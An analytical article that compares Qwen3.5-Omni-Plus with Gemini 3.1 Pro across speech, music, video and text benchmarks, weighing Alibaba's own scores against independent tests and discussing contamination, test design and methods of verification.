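Plus's results against Gemini 3.1 Pro look similar. It has a large lead, 7.6 points, on Omni-Cloze but trails on WorldSense and Video-MME. The Qwen team doesn't say whether it trained Qwen3.5-Omni on descriptions like those in Omni-Cloze. If it did, part of the lead probably comes from learning the test's style.

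There is also a good case for Omni-Cloze. Google's Gemini 2.5 models were among those that supplied observations for its descriptions, and professional annotators corrected the results against the videos. Across models, the scores correlate closely (0.91 out of a possible 1) with people's ratings of how detailed a description is. The test has about 2,000 clips and 70,000 gaps. Even if each clip counted as a single question, the standard error of Plus's lead would be only about 1.5 points.

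Ma and colleagues found that as Gemini 2.5 Pro's descriptions grew longer, they contained more correct details but also more invented ones. Omni-Cloze gives no credit for either a missing detail or a wrong one, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Missing and wrong details can be counted separately, but the Qwen team gives only the total score.

MMAR and URO-Bench have weaker links to Qwen. Ziyang Ma, a lead author of both MMAR and *Omni-Captioner*, lists the Qwen3-Omni technical report among his papers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. A Ziyang Ma, almost certainly the same person, is also named as an author of URO-Bench and a core contributor to Qwen3.5-Omni. Ruiyang Xu is also an author of MMAR.

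A matching name alone is weak evidence that two people are the same. MMAR lists a Yuxuan Wang at ByteDance, while Omni-Cloze lists one at Alibaba. Two names on the SongFormBench paper also appear in Qwen's list of contributors, but that isn't enough to establish a connection.

The results give little reason to think that the creators of MMAR or URO-Bench favoured Qwen. Plus trails Gemini on MMAR and on the understanding part of URO-Bench. When Ma and colleagues introduced MMAR in 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest of the 30 models they tested. These results don't prove that the tests are neutral, because a test can favour a model that still loses on it. The concern is much more serious for Omni-Cloze. Without Omni-Cloze, Plus would lead on two of seven audio-visual benchmarks instead of three of eight.

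### Text and still images

The technical report also has results for text and still images, but not for Gemini. It compares Plus only with Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct, Alibaba's model for text and pictures. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Test | Task | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Answer difficult science questions | 83.9 | 85.9 |
| AA-LCR | Reason over long documents | 57.0 | 62.0 |
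| IFBench | Follow written instructions | 52.6 | 51.1 |
| RealWorldQA | Answer questions about everyday photographs | 84.1 | 79.1 |
| CharXiv | Answer questions about scientific charts | 72.5 | 74.2 |
| LVBench | Answer questions about long videos, without sound | 71.2 | 68.6 |

This comparison shows roughly how much adding sound lowered text scores. Plus scores lower on 12 of the 14 text tests, higher on one and the same on one, with an average loss of 1.4 points. If the two models were equally good and the tests were independent, the text-and-image model would score higher on at least 12 of the 13 untied tests only about once in 600 times. The loss is therefore probably real, though small, and the team's claim that the model handles text "without degradation" is slightly too strong.

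Plus is ahead on 8 of the 24 still-image tests and behind on 15. It leads on all six silent-video tests, by 1.8 points on average, which fits the team's suggestion that training on pictures and sound together helps with video. Gaps on individual tests are less certain. AA-LCR, for example, has only 100 questions, so a 5-point difference on it has a standard error of about 7 points.

On MMMU-Pro, Gemini scored 80.5% in Google's own tests and Plus scored 73.9%, but the comparison is rough because the settings differed. Google ran Gemini with high reasoning, while Plus answered directly, and the two companies may have used different prompts. Reasoning may not explain the whole gap, because Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, another open model from Alibaba that probably also reasons first, scored 76.9%, still below Gemini. Gemini is likely stronger on this test, but it is unclear by how much under equal conditions.

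### What can outsiders check?

Anyone can send the same recordings to both APIs on the same day and publish the prompts, settings and answers. If Gemini uses 2,000 tokens of reasoning on each of MMAR's 1,000 questions, the output would cost about $24 at Google's price of $12 per million tokens, and the recordings should add only a few dollars. Running the test with Gemini's reasoning set to low, medium and high would show how much the undisclosed level affects its score.

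Such a test might not reproduce the March results, because the models behind the APIs can change. That may be why some of Plus's speech recognition error rates differ between the Qwen team's own tests in April and September. Neither company offers downloadable weights for these models, so researchers can't keep a copy and run it again years later.

Access to a model's weights would also help researchers check whether it was trained on the test questions. The weights don't reveal the training data, but researchers can use them to measure the probability the model assigns to any text. If it assigns a much higher probability to the exact wording of a test question than to several equally natural paraphrases, that would suggest it was trained on the original. An API that returns only finished answers makes this check much harder, so the safest alternative is to test both models on recordings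 made after their release.

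## Do tests by other groups agree?

Tests by other groups agree only partly with Alibaba's results. They put Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead on detailed questions about piano music and in spoken conversations with several turns, although Alibaba claims a lead for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus in music and dialogue. One test puts Plus ahead on video with sound, where Alibaba claims a tie. None of these tests covers speech translation.

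Few published tests include both models. Bradshaw, Bukey and colleagues (2026), in *PianoBench*, compared them on piano recordings, *OmniCompass* (2026) on videos with sound, and *Omni Demand Understanding* (2026) on working out what a user wants. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* covers spoken conversations in ten languages. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?*, tested Gemini and the smaller Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash on requests that people make during video calls. These are the main scores, in percent:

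| Test | Qwen3.5-Omni | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Effect on Alibaba's claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradshaw and colleagues: piano music | 63.2 (Plus) | 80.4 | Weakens the lead in music |
| *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* | 38.1 (version not given) | 54.4 | Weakens the lead in dialogue |
| *Omni Demand Understanding*: sound only | 74.7 (Plus) | 75.4 | Slightly weakens the lead in dialogue |
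| *Omni Demand Understanding*: sound and picture | 69.6 (Plus) | 72.6 | Roughly fits the claimed tie |
| *OmniCompass*: sound and picture | 44.3 (Plus) | 39.9 | Better for Plus than the claimed tie |
| Xin and colleagues: requests in video calls | 34.2 (Flash) | 56.9 | None, since Plus has no score |

The piano test is the most clearly independent, because its creators work at universities (Queen Mary, Carnegie Mellon and Cornell) that don't sell competing models.

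### Music

PianoBench has 250 four-option questions about short piano passages from teaching videos. Some are about single notes or chords and others about a whole passage, such as whether the accompaniment is a waltz. Bradshaw and colleagues gave each model the questions in four ways, with Gemini's reasoning set to medium:

| What the model received | Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 52.0 | 63.6 |
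| With the original piano sound | 63.2 | 80.4 |
| With the same notes played by a virtual piano | 62.4 | 78.4 |
| With the notes written out as text | 57.2 | 89.2 |

Gemini led Plus by 17.2 points with the original piano sound, which is more than four standard errors, but it also led by 11.6 points without any music. The music added 16.8 points to Gemini's score and 11.2 to Plus's, a difference of 14 questions that could be due to chance. However, Gemini had less room to improve, and the music reduced its errors by 46%, compared with 23% for Plus.

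The written notes list the pitch, loudness, start and length of every note. They helped Plus less than the sound did, so Plus can apparently pick up some things from sound that it can't work out from a list of numbers. Gemini's ability to reason before answering probably explains much of its advantage with written notes. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol scored 70.4% with written notes when it didn't reason and 85.6% with a medium amount of reasoning.

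Bradshaw and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps models connect notes with musical ideas but doesn't by itself make up for poor audio perception. Turning on reasoning did not improve the piano audio scores of two open models, Qwen3-Omni and Google's Gemma 4 12B.

In Alibaba's own music results, by contrast, Plus leads Gemini by 12.8 points on RUL-MuchoMusic. Both results could be right, because RUL-MuchoMusic covers many kinds of recordings and its questions come from general descriptions of the music, while PianoBench concentrates on what happens within a few seconds on one instrument.

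The choice of wrong answers is unlikely to explain either result. A small Qwen model helped choose tempting wrong answers for RUL-MuchoMusic, which Qwen3.5-Omni won, and Google's Gemma did the same for PianoBench, which Gemini 3.1 Pro won. If this put related models at a disadvantage, they won despite it.

*UniVerse* (2026), a test of music from underrepresented cultures, gives Alibaba's claim some support. Plus had the highest score, 74.4%, and led in four of the five skills that the paper discusses. Gemini 3 Flash led in the fifth, comparing pieces of music. But Gemini 3 Flash is Google's smaller model, so Plus's lead over it is only weak evidence of how Plus compares with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

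### Spoken conversation

Gemini beat Qwen3.5-Omni in all ten languages of the multi-turn test, with leads ranging from 11.0 points in Chinese to 19.2 in Spanish. The test uses recordings of people for English and synthetic speech for the other languages. If the Qwen model was Flash, Plus might have come closer. But mishearing was not the main problem, since the translation comparison showed that giving Qwen3.5-Omni correct transcripts didn't raise its score.

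This is a serious challenge to Alibaba's claim of a lead in dialogue, which depends mostly on the single-turn questions of VoiceBench.

The scores are much closer on working out what a user wants. Gemini leads by 0.7 points with sound alone and by 3.0 with video. The judge was Qwen3.6-Flash, another Alibaba model, so any bias toward a familiar style would probably have helped Plus.

Weaker evidence also favours Google in conversation. Wizwand's *Multiple-choice audio understanding on Audio MC*, a page that collects published scores, lists Gemini 3 Pro at 66.4, Plus at 39.4 and Flash at 25.4. These scores probably come from StepFun, a Chinese competitor whose models are also listed. Scale Labs also ranks Gemini 3 Pro first for spoken dialogue, with 54.7%, and the older Qwen3-Omni far behind. Both rankings are inconclusive because they test Gemini 3 Pro, the predecessor of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

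Plus does better at recognizing how a person speaks. Wizwand lists Plus at 85.6, StepFun's Step-Audio-R1.5 at 82.8 and Gemini 3 Pro at 72.4 on a test of this skill that is apparently StepFun's own. StepFun had no reason to make Plus look better than its own model, which makes the result more believable. The result also fits Plus's small lead on MMSU, Alibaba's main test of speech understanding.

### Video with sound

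*OmniCompass* gave both models 64 evenly spaced frames from each video, with the time of each frame and the matching sound. Plus was ahead on all three tasks:

| Task | Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Find when something happens | 14.0 | 9.0 |
| Find where it is in the picture | 50.5 | 45.8 |
| Answer questions | 68.4 | 64.9 |
| Average | 44.3 | 39.9 |

Each model did the tasks in two versions, one with only a written description and one with a reference image added. The combined scores here are lower than the score on either version, apparently because a model has to succeed on both.

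Plus may have done better here than on most of Alibaba's audio-visual tests because the models were given the same number of frames, which removes the advantage of Gemini's larger context window on long videos.

The test by Xin and colleagues is much closer to a real video call. They work at Renmin University and Tencent, and they used AI to generate 1,000 videos in Chinese and English. The model has to notice any spoken request and decide whether to reply at all. In 11.3% of the videos, the correct response is silence. A reply to one of the other videos scores

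L × I × (1 + C) / 2,

where L is 1 if the language is right, I is 1 if the reply addresses the right request, and C is 1 if the content is right. Each is 0 otherwise.

In one video, a teacher tells a class to keep their boards tilted and watch the wet paint flow, and a student then asks the assistant what to do next. If the assistant tells the student to keep watching the paint but lay the board flat, it follows the aim of the lesson but gets the content wrong, so it scores 1 × 1 × (1 + 0) / 2, or half a point. A reply that ignored the lesson altogether would score zero.

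Flash trails Gemini by 22.7 points, far too much to be due to chance. It scored 24.4% to Gemini's 53.0% when the request was ambiguous, and 3.7% to Gemini's 13.0% when a reply had to suit several people. On Qualcomm IVD, the most similar test in Alibaba's tables, the two were almost tied. Its questions are directly about what a camera shows, so they require much less judgement about what the user needs.

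Xin and colleagues conclude that recognizing a request and meeting its requirements are separate abilities. Tencent competes with both Alibaba and Google, so it has no obvious reason to favour Gemini. The result is a good reason not to choose Flash for video calls. It is weaker evidence about Plus, which beat Flash by wide margins on several of Alibaba's harder tests.

*EvaOmni* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that models could answer 14.4% of the questions in WorldSense, one of the audio-visual tests Alibaba used, from the text alone, 14.2% from the sound alone and 15.7% from the pictures alone. Gemini's 2.7-point lead on WorldSense is therefore weak evidence that it combines sound and pictures better than Qwen3.5-Omni does.

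Hu and colleagues checked EvaOmni's 1,027 questions for such shortcuts. The test also requires a model to mark when the evidence for its answer appears in the sound and the picture. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a newer Google model, had the highest accuracy at 79.4%, but its score fell to 35.1% when it also had to mark the evidence precisely. Human experts scored 94.3% on this stricter measure.

### Speech recognition

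Outside tests suggest that Plus recognizes speech well, but few compare it with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *GigaSpeechBench* (2026), which uses recordings of real-world speech, Plus had a lower error rate than Gemini 3 Flash in 13 of 14 results for low-resource languages. In iFlytek's test on its private recordings of less common languages, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Plus. The two tests used different Gemini models and covered different languages, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

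For recordings with several speakers, the better model depends on whether timing matters. *Omnilingual-MsASR* (2026) tested Gemini and Qwen's Plus model in six languages. Gemini did better in four of them on cpWER, a word error rate that also counts words credited to the wrong speaker. Plus did better in all six on tcpWER, which also requires each word's timing to be roughly right.

The difference is easy to see in Spanish:

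| Measure | Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Words and speakers (cpWER) | 39.5% | 25.7% |
| Words, speakers and times (tcpWER) | 86.4% | 138.5% |

Gemini usually wrote the right words for the right speaker but put them at the wrong times. A word at the wrong time can count as two errors, one missing word and one extra. Gemini's timing was also imprecise when it divided songs into parts.

For meeting minutes, identifying the right speaker usually matters more than exact timing, so Gemini looks like the better choice in most of these languages. Subtitles need accurate times, which favours Plus. But Plus failed to follow the required output format for 24% of the Spanish recordings, compared with 10% for Gemini, and a developer would have to handle those failures.

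### Long recordings

The two largest comparisons on long recordings come from Alibaba, so they are not independent. They are still useful, partly because their results conflict.

*VoiceGiraffe* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 1,500 multiple-choice questions about recordings that last 55 minutes on average. Plus scored 76.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5%. When the models instead described short clips and then answered from the descriptions, Gemini scored higher, with 75.1% to Plus's 66.2%.

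Ye and colleagues built the test in a way that favours Plus. Qwen3-Omni described each clip, Qwen3.5-Omni described the whole recording, and a Gemini model wrote questions from these descriptions. Eight people checked the finished questions, but no question would depend on a sound that the Qwen models had missed. Gemini 3 Flash's part in building OmniGAIA raises a similar problem.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MuLA-Bench*, found almost no difference overall. They used 5,038 open questions about recordings in 16 languages, with a median length of 37 minutes:

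| Questions about | Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| What people say | 66.8 | 72.1 |
| Laughter, applause, music and similar sounds | 42.1 | 26.6 |
| All questions | 60.9 | 61.3 |

Gemini leads by about five standard errors on what people say. This lead is more credible because the test comes from Alibaba, Qwen's developer, and Jin Xu of the Qwen team co-wrote it.

Gemini's low score on other sounds is surprising, because Yang and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to check many of those sounds in short excerpts while building the test. It can evidently recognize the sounds, but seems to have trouble finding a brief one in a long recording. Newer Google models have mostly overcome this, with Gemini 3.8 Flash scoring 55.3% on the same questions.

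### Copied scores and general rankings

Some reports that appear to confirm Alibaba's results only copy them. NVIDIA's *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) compares its own model with Flash, but uses official scores wherever they are available. A matching score in such a report doesn't mean that anyone has repeated Alibaba's test.

Another NVIDIA report, *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), lists Qwen3.5-Omni at 80.4% on MMAU, the broad test of sound understanding, while Alibaba reports 82.2% for Plus. NVIDIA's table doesn't name the version, and the most likely reason for the gap is that its figure is for Flash, since NVIDIA's own model is fairly small. Even if both figures are for Plus, a difference of 1.8 points on the 1,000-question set could easily be due to chance.

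Results from rival laboratories deserve less weight, even when the laboratories run the models themselves, because a company chooses which tests to publish and usually spends more effort on the settings for its own model. This matters most when the company's own model wins, and less when the company is comparing two competitors' models.

General rankings don't settle the question either. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 Omni Plus* gives Plus 20 points on the company's Intelligence Index, slightly above the median of 17 for comparable models, but the index doesn't test audio. The company's speech-to-speech leaderboard includes the live version of Plus but can't include Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has no speech output.
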